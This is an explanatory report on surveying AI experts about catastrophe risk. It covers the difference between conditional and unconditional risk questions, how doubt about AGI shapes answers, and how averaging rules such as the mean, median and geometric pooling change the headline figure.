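# Asking Experts About AI Risk When They Disagree on Whether AGI Is Possible: Conditional and Unconditional Questions

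## Two questions about the same risk, and the people who answer them

For more than a decade, researchers have surveyed AI experts about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Newspapers and officials quote the experts' probabilities as "the risk from AI". Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary between surveys. Some experts expect AGI within a few years, while others doubt that anyone will build it this century, or ever. Both groups get the same questionnaire, and their answers can depend heavily on whether they are asked how likely an AI catastrophe is, or how likely one would be if AGI were built.

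Suppose a machine learning researcher thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving this century and that, if it does arrive, catastrophe has a 2% chance of following. If asked what the risk is, she could correctly answer 2%. She could also correctly answer 0.1%, which is 5% of 2% (ignoring, for now, catastrophes that weaker AI might cause). The two answers differ by a factor of twenty, even though they reflect the same beliefs.

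### The arithmetic behind the two answers

A probability here is a degree of belief, since there are no past AGIs from which to calculate a frequency. One standard way to interpret it is through bets. Someone who gives AGI a 5% probability thinks a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives is worth about $5.

A conditional probability is a degree of belief on a supposition. P(catastrophe | AGI), read as "the probability of catastrophe given AGI", has this definition:

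P(catastrophe | AGI) = P(catastrophe and AGI) / P(AGI)

The conditional probability of catastrophe given AGI corresponds to a bet on catastrophe in which both sides take back their stakes if AGI never arrives. It equals P(catastrophe and AGI) / P(AGI), a ratio that has a value only when P(AGI) is above zero.

Every catastrophe happens either in a world where AGI arrives or in a world where it doesn't. The two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up, and rewriting each with the definition above gives the law of total probability:

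P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(catastrophe | no AGI)

All the terms have to cover the same period, say up to 2100. The left-hand side is the respondent's *unconditional risk*, her probability of catastrophe with everything considered, including the chance that AGI never comes. P(catastrophe | AGI) is her *conditional risk*. The *condition* is what she has to suppose, including any definition and date the survey gives for it.

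The last term is easy to forget. Suppose the same researcher gives catastrophe a 0.2% chance if AGI does not arrive. Her unconditional estimate is then 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.002 = 0.0029, or 0.29%. Nearly two thirds of that comes from worlds without AGI, so the figure mostly reflects her view of other risks. A colleague who gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving and shares both of her conditional estimates would put the unconditional risk at 1.82%, about six times her figure, even though they agree on how dangerous AGI would be.

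There is plenty of evidence for giving that last term some weight. A 2025 report on the future of AI research, from a presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, describes autonomous weapons already in use in war, AI-driven cybercrime, and a chemistry system that produced highly toxic molecules once its users flipped a sign in its objective. None of these requires AGI. Working researchers have similar concerns. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from University College London (UCL) with 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Asked for the one thing that worried them most, 10.6% of those who answered named malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation, and only 3% existential risk.

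That 3% is easy to overinterpret, because a person can give extinction a sizeable probability and still worry more about a smaller, likelier harm. Most of the harms on the list, such as job losses or fake news, are also much less severe than what counts as a catastrophe in a survey on extinction. The size of the no-AGI term depends on how severe a harm must be to count. It could be close to zero if the harm must kill everyone, and much larger if, say, an attack that kills a million people is enough.

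### Four reasons to doubt AGI

In this report, an *AGI doubter* is someone who gives AGI a low probability within the period in question, and an *AGI expecter* is someone who gives it a high probability. Doubters have quite different reasons for their low estimates, and those reasons affect what they have to do to answer a conditional question.

Some people hold that AGI is impossible in principle. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human intelligence comes from a kind of complex system that no mathematics can model well enough to reproduce, and that a computer can only run mathematics. For a reader they have fully convinced, P(AGI) is zero, so the ratio that defines conditional risk is zero divided by zero. Such a reader can tick "never" if a survey offers the box, as Müller and Bostrom's did, but "suppose AGI arrives" sounds to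 him like "suppose someone builds a perpetual motion machine". If he writes 0% for the conditional risk, he may only be repeating that the condition can't happen. Few people put P(AGI) at exactly zero, though, and the conditional question makes sense to those who don't, such as the researcher with her 5%.

Other experts doubt only the date. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on his blog. His entry for a robot with any real idea of its own existence, or with a six-year-old's understanding of other people, was "not in my lifetime", but he wasn't claiming that such a machine can't exist. Someone with this view can doubt that AGI will arrive by 2040 and still expect it by 2200. They can answer conditional questions without contradicting themselves, but a date in the condition changes what they have to imagine. "If AGI arrives by 2040" describes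 a world in which progress went much faster than they think likely and people had less time to prepare. They may well consider that world more dangerous than one where AGI arrives when they expect it, and their conditional risk estimate should then be higher too.

A third group doubts the current methods. Alan Mackworth, who chaired the AAAI report's chapter on AI with a physical body, writes that a system cannot learn how to act in the world by passively taking in text or video. But he also writes that there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles to embodied agents that perform as well as humans or better. TechSpot reports that Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, told New Scientist he was critical of the vast investments in scaling, which means adding computing power and data to existing kinds of model. Yet Russell co-chaired the same report's chapter on ethics and safety, which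 sets out the case that machines more capable than people would end up in control. Someone can therefore think scaling is a dead end and still think AGI would be dangerous.

A conditional question leaves the kind of machine unspecified, which is a problem for experts who doubt that AGI is possible. Someone who expects AGI probably reads "if AGI arrives" and pictures a much better language model. Someone who thinks language models can't get there has to picture a system built on principles nobody has found yet, and has little basis for judging whether it would be safe. The two may give the same conditional risk, or very different ones, while thinking about different machines.

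The remaining objection is that "AGI" is too vague to have a probability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, argue that no threshold of capability sets off sudden effects on the world. If they are right, "when AGI arrives" doesn't refer to an event whose probability a forecaster could estimate. The last of the nine predictions for the coming year in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* is simply "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that the report gives no definition to grade it by. Experts' answers also depend heavily on wording. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a large survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for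 the full automation of labour. The same person could count as expecting AGI or doubting it, depending on which of these a survey calls AGI.

A precise condition answers part of this objection. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, counts a system as AGI if it beats the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. People can forecast this even if they dispute the name. But Sarma and colleagues find that people still disagree substantially even when they share a definition and the same information. Some critics also object to the probabilities themselves. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking AI researchers to forecast treats them as having privileged access to the future, and that the resulting numbers hide the diversity and uncertainty among the researchers. However the condition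 is worded, a respondent who agrees with them may skip the question or give a number she doesn't believe.

### How common the doubt is

The most quoted figure comes from a survey with 475 respondents that AAAI ran alongside its panel between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Of those who answered the relevant question, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. This result doesn't show when they expected AGI or whether they thought other methods could produce it, so it is a mistake to read it as "three quarters of AI researchers don't expect AGI."

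The Decoder reports that 53% of the respondents came from North America and 67% from academia, so people from the companies that build the largest models were a minority at most. Respondents also seem to have chosen which themes to answer. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, and nearly all the percentages in the ethics and safety chapter are multiples of 1/160, which suggests that about 160 people answered those questions. The 76% may therefore be based on far fewer than 475 answers, from people who chose to give an opinion on AGI.

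The UCL survey came closer to asking about AGI itself. According to Tech Brew (2025), 51% of its respondents said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral. The question again set no time limit. Some of the 24% may think AGI is likely but not inevitable. The 51% is compatible with AAAI's 76%. If the two samples represented the same population, at least 27% of researchers would have to believe both that AGI is inevitable and that scaling current methods probably won't produce it, which is roughly Mackworth's position.

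Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examines in more detail how doubt about AGI relates to worry about risk. Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academics who had published on machine learning. Under his demanding definition, AGI is AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% agreed that existing machine learning paradigms can produce it, and 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". The ten or so safety researchers in the sample disagreed with that second statement much more strongly than the others did. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.86, compared with 3.18 among academics and 2.93 in industry.

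People who thought AGI too distant to worry about were also more likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was modest, at 0.33, so differences on one statement account for about a ninth of the variation in the other. Since 42% of the sample agreed that AGI was too distant to worry about and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Perhaps they had catastrophes from weaker AI in mind, or read "worth worrying about" as a remark about their own priorities. Field's wording combines a forecast with a judgement of importance, so his data can't be used to distinguish these explanations. His sample is also small, with a response rate of about 10%, and it includes a group of safety researchers recruited through the fellowship that supported the work. The 27% and the 42% are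 best taken as rough indications.

All of these answers predate 2026, and expert opinion has moved since. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all shifted towards earlier dates. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, many respondents said they had had to revise their predictions within the last few months. According to the headline of Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), experts were saying by November that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year, with AI already speeding up research.

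Lee reports that LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, put the median date for AGI at 2050. With a median that late, many experts asked a question that stops at 2035 will still doubt AGI will arrive by then. The people and question wordings in the 2026 panels differed from AAAI's and Field's, so subtracting one result from another can't show how far doubt has fallen.

The progress of 2026 also affects some reasons for doubt more than others. It most weakens the view that current methods can't lead to AGI, because those methods produced the systems now speeding up AI research. People whose doubt was about timing now expect AGI sooner. The progress barely affects Landgrebe and Smith's argument, which is compatible with any achievement short of AGI itself. Better systems may even make the vagueness of "AGI" a bigger problem, because the closer AI comes to meeting the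 various definitions, the more room two well-informed people have to disagree about whether AGI has already arrived.

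## What averaging over a divided panel does to the figure

Survey reports usually reduce the answers to one figure. The method hardly matters when respondents roughly agree, but it matters a great deal when they fall into two camps. Suppose a panel has three doubters and two expecters. The doubters give AGI a 5% chance of arriving this century and put the risk of catastrophe at 2% if it does. The expecters give AGI a 90% chance and put the risk at 20% if it arrives. For simplicity, assume all five think there will be no catastrophe without AGI. Each person's unconditional risk is then the product of their two answers, which is 0.1% for a doubter and 18% for an expecter.

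*Pooling* means combining several people's probabilities into one. The simplest way is to take the mean, which is 7.3% here. The median, or middle answer, is 0.1%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 18% becomes 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22, and 0.1% becomes about 0.001. Multiplying the five odds, taking the fifth root and converting back to a probability gives about 0.9%.

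A newspaper could therefore report that experts put the risk at 7.3%, 0.9% or 0.1%, and each figure would be correctly calculated from the same five questionnaires.

Replacing one doubter with an expecter raises the median from 0.1% to 18%, but the mean only from 7.3% to 10.8%. The geometric mean of odds rises from 0.9% to 2.5%. A larger panel can have the same problem. If 501 of 1,001 respondents are doubters, the median is 0.1%, and if one of them changes camp, it is 18%. Real panels include people with views in between, so the median changes less abruptly, but a small change in who answers can still move it a long way. When as few people respond as in Field's survey, the median may depend on which camp is more willing to fill in questionnaires.

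The mean is steadier because it rises by about 1.8 percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of expecters. But the two expecters' answers account for 99% of the mean. If all three doubters lowered their answers from 0.1% to one in a million, the mean would still round to 7.2%.

### Four values for the panel's conditional risk

A reader who wants to know how dangerous the panel thinks AGI would be can pool the five conditional answers, but the three rules again give different results. A reader who has only the published averages can divide the mean unconditional risk by the mean probability of AGI. This follows the definition of conditional probability, but it gives 18.6%, twice the mean of the panellists' conditional answers.

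| Method | Unconditional risk, 3 doubters and 2 expecters | Unconditional risk, 2 doubters and 3 expecters | Conditional risk, 3 doubters and 2 expecters | Conditional risk, 2 doubters and 3 expecters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 18% | 2% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.9% | 2.5% | 5.3% | 8.4% |
| Mean | 7.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Mean unconditional risk divided by mean probability of AGI | – | – | 18.6% | 19.4% |

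To see where the extra comes from, write *p* for a person's probability of AGI and *q* for their conditional risk. Each person's *p* equals the panel's mean *p* plus some deviation, and likewise for *q*. If you multiply the two and average over the panel, the terms with only one deviation vanish, because deviations from a mean average out to zero. This leaves

mean(*pq*) = mean(*p*) × mean(*q*) + cov(*p*, *q*)

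where the covariance, cov(*p*, *q*), is the average product of the two deviations. It is positive when people who think AGI likelier also tend to think it more dangerous. In the example, mean(*p*) is 0.39 and mean(*q*) is 0.092, so their product is about 0.036. The covariance is about 0.037. Just over half of the 7.3% is there only because the same people gave high answers to both questions.

Dividing both sides by mean(*p*) gives the figure from the published averages:

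mean(*pq*) / mean(*p*) = mean(*q*) + cov(*p*, *q*) / mean(*p*)

which is 9.2% plus 9.4%. The left-hand side is also a weighted average of the conditional answers, with each person weighted by their belief in AGI. An expecter at 90% counts for 18 times as much as a doubter at 5%. The two expecters together hold 12/13 of the weight and the three doubters share the remaining 1/13.

This explains why the last row of the table barely changes when a doubter becomes an expecter. It would also barely change if an expecter became a doubter. With one expecter for every nine doubters, the ratio would still be 14%, although the mean conditional answer would be 3.8%. A reader who sees the 14% can't tell that nine tenths of the panel said 2%.

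The covariance can also be negative. If the conditional answers are swapped, so that the doubters say 20% and the expecters 2%, the mean conditional answer becomes 12.8% and the ratio only 3.4%. Such a panel could exist, since someone may think AGI is far off because it would need machines of an unfamiliar and dangerous kind. Field found a modest correlation between the two kinds of doubt, which suggests that real panels tend to have a positive covariance, but a smaller gap than in the original example, where members differ only by camp.

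Suppose instead that the catastrophe is an asteroid strike, and that none of the five thinks AGI affects its probability. The doubters put the risk at 2% whether or not AGI arrives, and the expecters put it at 20% either way. If you average the whole panel's probabilities and then condition on AGI, the risk is 18.6% with AGI and 3.2% without it. AGI seems to multiply the risk of an asteroid strike by about six, which no member of the panel believes.

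Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, discuss this failure in general terms. Two events that every member considers independent can become dependent in the average. Dietrich and List don't think this rules out averaging, partly because a very wide class of pooling rules has the same problem, and partly because a group needn't preserve independence that is merely accidental. But the asteroid panel's independence isn't accidental, because it reflects each member's view about causes, and the pooled figure contradicts that view.

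### When 18.6% is the right answer

The ratio makes sense if you trust the five experts equally and believe exactly one of them has the right probabilities, but don't know which. Suppose you then learn that AGI has arrived. The expecters gave this 90% and the doubters 5%, so by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the probability that the right expert is an expecter rises from 2/5 to 12/13. The ratio uses these same updated weights, and your probability of catastrophe becomes 18.6%.

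The weak point is the assumption that one person is right about everything. An engineer may foresee AGI because she understands how performance grows with computing power, but know little about whether anyone could control it. Anyone who accepts this has no reason to trust her more on the danger because she was right about the date, and should stay with something like 9.2%. The choice between 9.2% and 18.6% therefore depends partly on whether being right about the arrival of AGI makes someone more credible about its consequences, which we can't determine from the survey answers.

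The unconditional figure depends on a similar judgement. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2014) develops a "premise-based" approach, in which a group first pools its probabilities for basic events, and the results then constrain the probabilities of events that depend on them. A survey analyst could extend the idea to conditional probabilities by pooling *p* and *q* separately and multiplying. That gives 39% times 9.2%, or 3.6%, which omits the covariance between *p* and *q*. An analyst might prefer this method if different people are good at the two questions. She could even give machine learning researchers more weight on whether AGI will arrive and safety researchers more weight on what would follow. But if the two beliefs are linked, as they are for someone whose whole picture of AI is either right or wrong, then 3.6% leaves out half of the risk.

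Multiplying the median probability of AGI by the median conditional risk doesn't reliably give the median unconditional risk either. For example, three people might give AGI probabilities of 5%, 50% and 90%, and conditional risks of 20%, 10% and 2%, respectively. The medians are 50% and 10%, which multiply to 5%. But the three unconditional risks are 1%, 5% and 1.8%, so their median is 1.8%.

### Averaging and then supposing, or the other way round

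When an analyst pools beliefs using the mean, the result depends on whether the analyst pools everyone's beliefs and then supposes that AGI arrives, or has each person suppose it before pooling. The first order gives 18.6% and the second gives 9.2%.

Dietrich argues in *A theory of Bayesian groups* that if a group is to behave like a single rational agent, its beliefs after learning something should be the same whichever order it used. The mean doesn't meet this requirement, and he writes that for anyone who accepts the Bayesian view of rationality, the failure is "a death penalty for the averaging rule".

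He also adopts a betting argument from earlier work, which the panel can illustrate. Suppose a fund trades at the panel's average probabilities. Today it will pay $18.60 for a ticket that returns $100 if AGI leads to catastrophe, with the price refunded if AGI never arrives. If AGI does arrive, each panellist's conditional risk becomes their unconditional risk. The average of the five is then 9.2%, so the fund will sell the same ticket for $9.20, losing $9.40. If AGI never arrives, the fund loses nothing on the ticket, but a trader who also makes a side bet against AGI can take money from the fund either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*.

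The fund's managers could reply that once AGI has arrived, they should trust the doubters less than the expecters, since the doubters gave it only a 5% chance. If they shift the weights to 1/13 for the doubters and 12/13 for the expecters, they value the ticket at $18.60 both before and after AGI arrives, and nobody can exploit them. They can be exploited if they keep equal weights for ever. This is a good defence of averaging as a way to form beliefs today, but it doesn't help a survey organisation that averages with equal weights every year.

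Geometric pooling avoids the problem without changing any weights. In the example, a doubter gives 0.1% to AGI with catastrophe, 4.9% to AGI without catastrophe and 95% to no AGI, while an expecter gives them 18%, 72% and 10%. The method takes the geometric mean of the five experts' probabilities for each outcome, then scales the three results to add up to 100%, which gives 1.5%, 26.7% and 71.8%. The pooled probability of AGI is therefore 28.2%, and the conditional risk is 1.5 divided by 28.2, or 5.3%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds of the five conditional answers gives exactly the same result.

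This holds generally. Statisticians call a pooling rule *externally Bayesian* if the group ends up with the same beliefs whether its members update on new data before pooling or the group updates afterwards, provided the members agree on how probable the data would be under each hypothesis. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) traces the term to Madansky in 1964. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, the only such rule is weighted geometric pooling with weights that sum to one. Dietrich proves related theorems for groups that learn that an event has occurred, such as the arrival of AGI. These theorems all require some form of geometric pooling, and none allows the ordinary mean.

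Anyone who works from published figures could be misled here. The pooled unconditional risk was 1.5% when we calculated it with three outcomes, but 0.9% when we took the geometric mean of odds directly, which uses only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe. Both calculations are correct because, as Pettigrew and Weisberg point out in *Geometric Pooling*, the geometric pool has a definite value only once someone has specified the list of outcomes.

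The theorem therefore doesn't help a survey that pools each question separately. Taking the geometric mean of odds would give 29.2% for AGI and 0.9% for catastrophe, and dividing the second by the first gives 2.9%, not 5.3%. To get consistent answers, analysts have to pool respondents' complete sets of beliefs, which they can do only if each respondent answered both questions and they recorded which respondent gave each answer.

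### The case for the plain mean

Statisticians had already written extensively about combining experts' probabilities by 1986, when Genest and Zidek's *Combining Probability Distributions* critiqued the field and included an extensive annotated bibliography. The mean, which the literature calls the *linear pool*, has remained the usual choice, and not only because it is simple.

Dietrich and List set out the classic theorem in favour of averaging. A group might want its probability for each event to depend only on its members' probabilities for that event, and might also want to adopt any opinion that all its members share. If there are more than two possible states of the world, only linear pools (averages with fixed weights) meet both requirements.

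The first requirement protects a survey against manipulation. With the mean, the panel's unconditional risk is 7.3% however many other questions the analyst includes. With the geometric rule, it is 0.9% or 1.5%, depending on whether the calculation distinguishes worlds with AGI from worlds without it, so an analyst could lower or raise the figure by choosing which outcomes to distinguish.

Dietrich and List think this justifies the linear pool as a fair procedure but not as the best way to find the truth. Each person's weight also has to stay the same across events, or the pooled probabilities may not add up. An analyst who wants to trust one set of experts on timing and another on danger therefore can't do so within a linear pool, and has to pool *p* and *q* separately.

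The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against the geometric mean of odds with an example in which the pooled probabilities don't add up to 100%. Three experts consider three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, the pooled probability of each event should be a third. The geometric mean of odds gives 32.5% for each, so the total falls 2.6 percentage points short. A commenter replies that you can rescale the three numbers to add up to 100%. The essayist objects that the probability of one event would then go up merely because someone also asked about the other two.

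The essay also argues that if one expert gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it one in a billion, a decision-maker should mostly care about the possibility that the first is right. Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, so moving from 1% to 3% matters a lot, while moving from one in ten thousand to one in a billion hardly matters. The mean reflects this, but the geometric mean of odds gives equal weight to equal ratios. It therefore responds far more strongly to the second change, which divides the odds by about 100,000, than to the first, which roughly triples them.

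A reader of the essay offers a counterexample in which ten people estimate the chance of winning the lottery with random numbers. Nine say one in a hundred million and the tenth says one in ten. The mean is about 1%, which would make lottery tickets an excellent investment. The author replies with a case that has the same numbers. Ten people estimate their chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine base their estimate on the sequence's length and say about one in a hundred million. The tenth looks it up in a database, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten.

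You can't tell from the numbers alone which case you are in, and in AI risk each camp tends to think the case that suits it applies. Doubters see those who expect AGI as the person who misunderstands lotteries, while those who expect AGI think the doubters haven't looked in the database. An analyst who picks a pooling rule because it handles one case well has taken a side, probably without noticing.

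### The case for geometric pooling

Much of the support for geometric pooling comes from situations in which people have seen different evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people who start with the same beliefs about two coin tosses. One sees the first toss land heads and the other sees the second land tails, so between them they know the result. The mean of their updated beliefs gives the true sequence a probability of only a third, whereas the geometric pool gives it 100%.

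They also object that other rules pass the same test, including one based on the harmonic mean, so the example doesn't single out the geometric pool. Their other objection is that the geometric pool requires each person to report a probability for every possible sequence, when it would be easier for people just to say what they saw.

Another of their examples is closer to a survey. Two people try to work out how biased a coin is. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. The mean of their beliefs about the bias has two humps, around 70% and 30%, with little in between. The combined evidence is 100 heads in 200 tosses, which points to a fair coin. Geometric pooling correctly produces a single hump at 50%, but it understates the strength of the evidence, as if there had been only 100 tosses.

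Doubters and expecters have mostly read the same papers and used the same chatbots, so a compromise between them doesn't gain credibility the way one between these coin watchers would. Sarma and colleagues found that shared information doesn't end such disagreements. When people interpret the same evidence differently, their estimates may well form two humps because one camp is right and the other is wrong, and then a compromise figure is the one value we have reason to doubt. Models with separate groups keep both humps for that reason.

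Shared evidence also rules out a more extreme method. Dietrich and List discuss *multiplicative pooling*, which multiplies the probabilities without taking a root. They recommend it when people's opinions rest on private information, because independent pieces of evidence should reinforce one another. If the five panellists had each done secret experiments, and had thought catastrophe and safety equally likely beforehand, their conditional risks would combine to about one in 1.9 million, far below any panellist's own estimate. The result depends heavily on those starting beliefs, which surveys on AI risk don't ask about. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a simpler case. If two people each reach 25% from independent evidence, the right combined answer is 10% if they both started at 50%, but 50% if they both started at 10%.

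A commenter on that essay makes a more practical argument from track records, citing data from Metaculus, a forecasting website, on which medians and the geometric mean of odds were consistently more accurate than the mean for single yes-or-no questions. The commenter also simulated experts checking on a developing situation at random times. Those who check later know more and tend to give more extreme answers, so a rule that gives extreme answers more influence does better.

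That is real evidence, but it comes from questions that people could check afterwards, and we can't learn much about a single unprecedented event from an average over hundreds of such questions. The simulation works because extreme answers come from better-informed people. On AI risk, 0.1% is the more extreme answer, but the two camps disagree about whether the people who give it are better informed.

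The research on calibration is mixed too. A forecaster is calibrated if the things she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Hora proved in 2004 that averaging two different calibrated forecasts of a quantity, such as the year AGI arrives, always produces an uncalibrated one, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends this result. But according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), Hora also found that averaging can improve calibration when the individual forecasters are overconfident, because it usually makes the combined forecast less confident.

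Statisticians have tools for correcting a badly calibrated average. The *beta-transformed linear pool* takes the mean and adjusts it towards or away from the extremes. Choosing the size of the adjustment requires past forecasts and their outcomes, but there have been no AGI catastrophes. *Forecast combinations* also describes trimming, which means discarding some of the forecasts before averaging. Dropping the highest and lowest answers from our panel changes the mean from 7.3% to 6.1%. This doesn't help much, because trimming is meant for outliers and neither camp is made up of outliers.

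### What a zero does

If one of the doubters becomes certain that AGI is impossible, his estimate of the unconditional risk becomes exactly zero. The mean falls from 7.26% to 7.24% and the median stays at 0.1%. But the geometric mean of odds falls to zero, whatever the other four think, because it is the fifth root of the product of all five experts' odds, and one of those is now zero.

The problem gets worse if someone else is certain that AGI will arrive. Every possible outcome then has a zero from at least one person, so there is nothing left to scale up to 100%. Dietrich excludes such panels from his theorems. He thinks this is reasonable because nobody should have grounds for completely ruling out what turns out to be the truth. That may be a fair demand of ideal reasoners, but some participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament entered zeros.

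A common fix is to replace each zero with a small number, but the result then depends on which number is chosen. If the new sceptic's unconditional risk is set to one in a million, the geometric mean of odds is 0.22%. If it is set to one in a billion, the result is 0.05%. Hardly anyone can tell by introspection whether they consider a risk to be one in a million or one in a billion, yet the choice changes the panel's result by a factor of about four.

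The conditional question has a different problem with zeros. Someone who gives AGI no chance has no defined conditional risk, so he may leave the question blank. The four remaining answers are 2%, 2%, 20% and 20%, which raises the mean from 9.2% to 11% and the median from 2% to 11%. The panel seems to have become more worried about AGI, although the only change is that one panellist has become more sceptical about it. If he writes 0% instead, the mean falls to 8.8%.

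Before pooling the answers, an analyst needs to know what each zero means. It may be a small number that the respondent rounded down, a belief that the event is impossible, or a protest against the question. The analyst can replace a rounded zero with an explicit range of values, so that readers see how much the pooled figure depends on the choice. A claim of impossibility is a valid answer to the unconditional question, but the report should count it separately from answers to the conditional question because it doesn't answer that one.

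### Is the mean a distortion?

People who worry about AI risk sometimes complain that doubters drag the average down, while people who don't worry complain that a few alarmed respondents push it up. Both complaints can be true of the same average. Nobody on the panel holds the 7.3% figure, which is 73 times a doubter's estimate and less than half of an expecter's.

The average can still be the right figure to use. The average roll of a die is 3.5, which no die ever shows, but it is the right number for working out what a bet is worth. A government official who trusts the five experts equally and has to decide now how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe has good reason to use 7.3%. That figure should include the doubters' view that AGI probably won't arrive, because money spent on preparing for AGI does less good if it never comes.

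Panels with very different beliefs about how dangerous AGI would be can produce the same mean unconditional risk of 7.3%, so it is a mistake to read that figure as an estimate of the danger. The mean would be 7.3% if five people all gave AGI a 39% chance and put the conditional risk at 18.6%, or if they all gave AGI a 90% chance and put the conditional risk at 8.1%. A regulator deciding what safety tests to require of a company about to build AGI needs to know the conditional risk, which can't be worked out from the 7.3% alone.

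The mean conditional risk of 9.2% is the panel's estimate of the risk if AGI arrives, and three of the five panelists give AGI only a 5% chance of arriving. Quoting the figure as "the risk from AI" would drop that condition, a mistake a campaigner might be tempted to make because the figure is higher than the mean unconditional risk.

Using a figure from one question to answer the other therefore distorts its meaning, but the mean itself is not a distortion as long as the report states what was averaged.

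An analyst can also report a range instead of a single number. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, consider this option, called *imprecise probabilities*, though they conclude that no one strategy suits every occasion. Our panel's unconditional risk would be 0.1% to 18%, and its conditional risk 2% to 20%. The conditional range is the same whether you condition before or after pooling, since every weighted average of the five conditional risks lies between 2% and 20%. However, one eccentric respondent can set either end of the range, and a range this wide gives a decision-maker little guidance.

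The table below gives each method's result for the original five people.

| Rule | Result | Question it answers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of unconditional risks | 7.3% | What probability should someone use today who trusts all five equally? | Gives no estimate of how dangerous AGI would be |
| Median of unconditional risks | 0.1% | What is the middle respondent's overall risk? | Can jump when a few people join or leave |
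| Geometric mean of odds, unconditional | 0.9% | What is a compromise that gives equal importance to equal ratios of odds? | One zero makes it zero; a finer list of outcomes changes it to 1.5% |
| Mean *p* times mean *q* | 3.6% | What is the overall risk if skill at judging AGI's arrival and skill at judging its danger are unrelated? | Leaves out the covariance, here half of the mean risk |
| Mean of conditional risks | 9.2% | How dangerous do the five think AGI would be, with an equal say for each? | Rises if the firmest doubters leave the question blank |
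| Median of conditional risks | 2% | How dangerous does the middle respondent think AGI would be? | Same jumps as the other median, and the same trouble with blanks |
| Geometric pool over all outcomes, then conditioned on AGI | 5.3% | What should a group believe given AGI if the order of pooling and updating must not matter? | Undefined if anyone gives AGI zero; needs each person's full set of answers |
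| Mean unconditional risk divided by mean probability of AGI | 18.6% | What should someone who trusts all five equally today believe on learning that AGI has arrived? | Assumes that foresight about AGI's arrival carries over to its danger; hardly changes with the number of doubters |
| Range of answers | 0.1% to 18% unconditional, 2% to 20% conditional | How far apart are the panellists? | One extreme respondent can set either end |

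## Reading a published risk figure: which question was asked

People who read about a survey usually see one number rather than each respondent's answers to both questions, and the headline may not make clear which question produced it. In January 2024 newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes those headlines and argues that the survey behind them may have leaned towards alarm. The headlines also didn't reflect what the survey asked. It had four differently worded questions about such outcomes, none of them about extinction alone, and one told respondents to assume that machines would come to outperform people at everything.

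Six checks usually establish what a figure means. They require the questionnaire itself, because abstracts and press releases tend to leave out the details.

1. Read the exact wording of the outcome. Extinction, permanent loss of control and ten million deaths are different events, and an expert may give each a different probability.
2. Look for a condition. It may follow "assume", "given", "if" or "barring", and it may be in brackets or in the instructions above the question.
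3. Find the time limit. If a question stops at 2050, someone who expects AGI in 2080 has to answer as a doubter. With no limit, the same person answers as an expecter.
4. Find out whether the number is a mean, a median or the share of respondents above some threshold.
5. Find out who received the invitation and how many of them replied.
6. Check whether respondents could say that AGI will never arrive, and what the analysts did with those answers.

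Some published figures measure policy preferences rather than probabilities. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% may still want a slowdown because so much is at stake, while one who puts it at 20% may oppose a slowdown because she expects a less careful country to continue development.

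The UCL survey's question about people's greatest worry didn't produce probabilities either. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* still answers its title question with "our survey suggests not", although the UCL team says the value of the responses was not in prediction.

### A "never" box, and then a question without one

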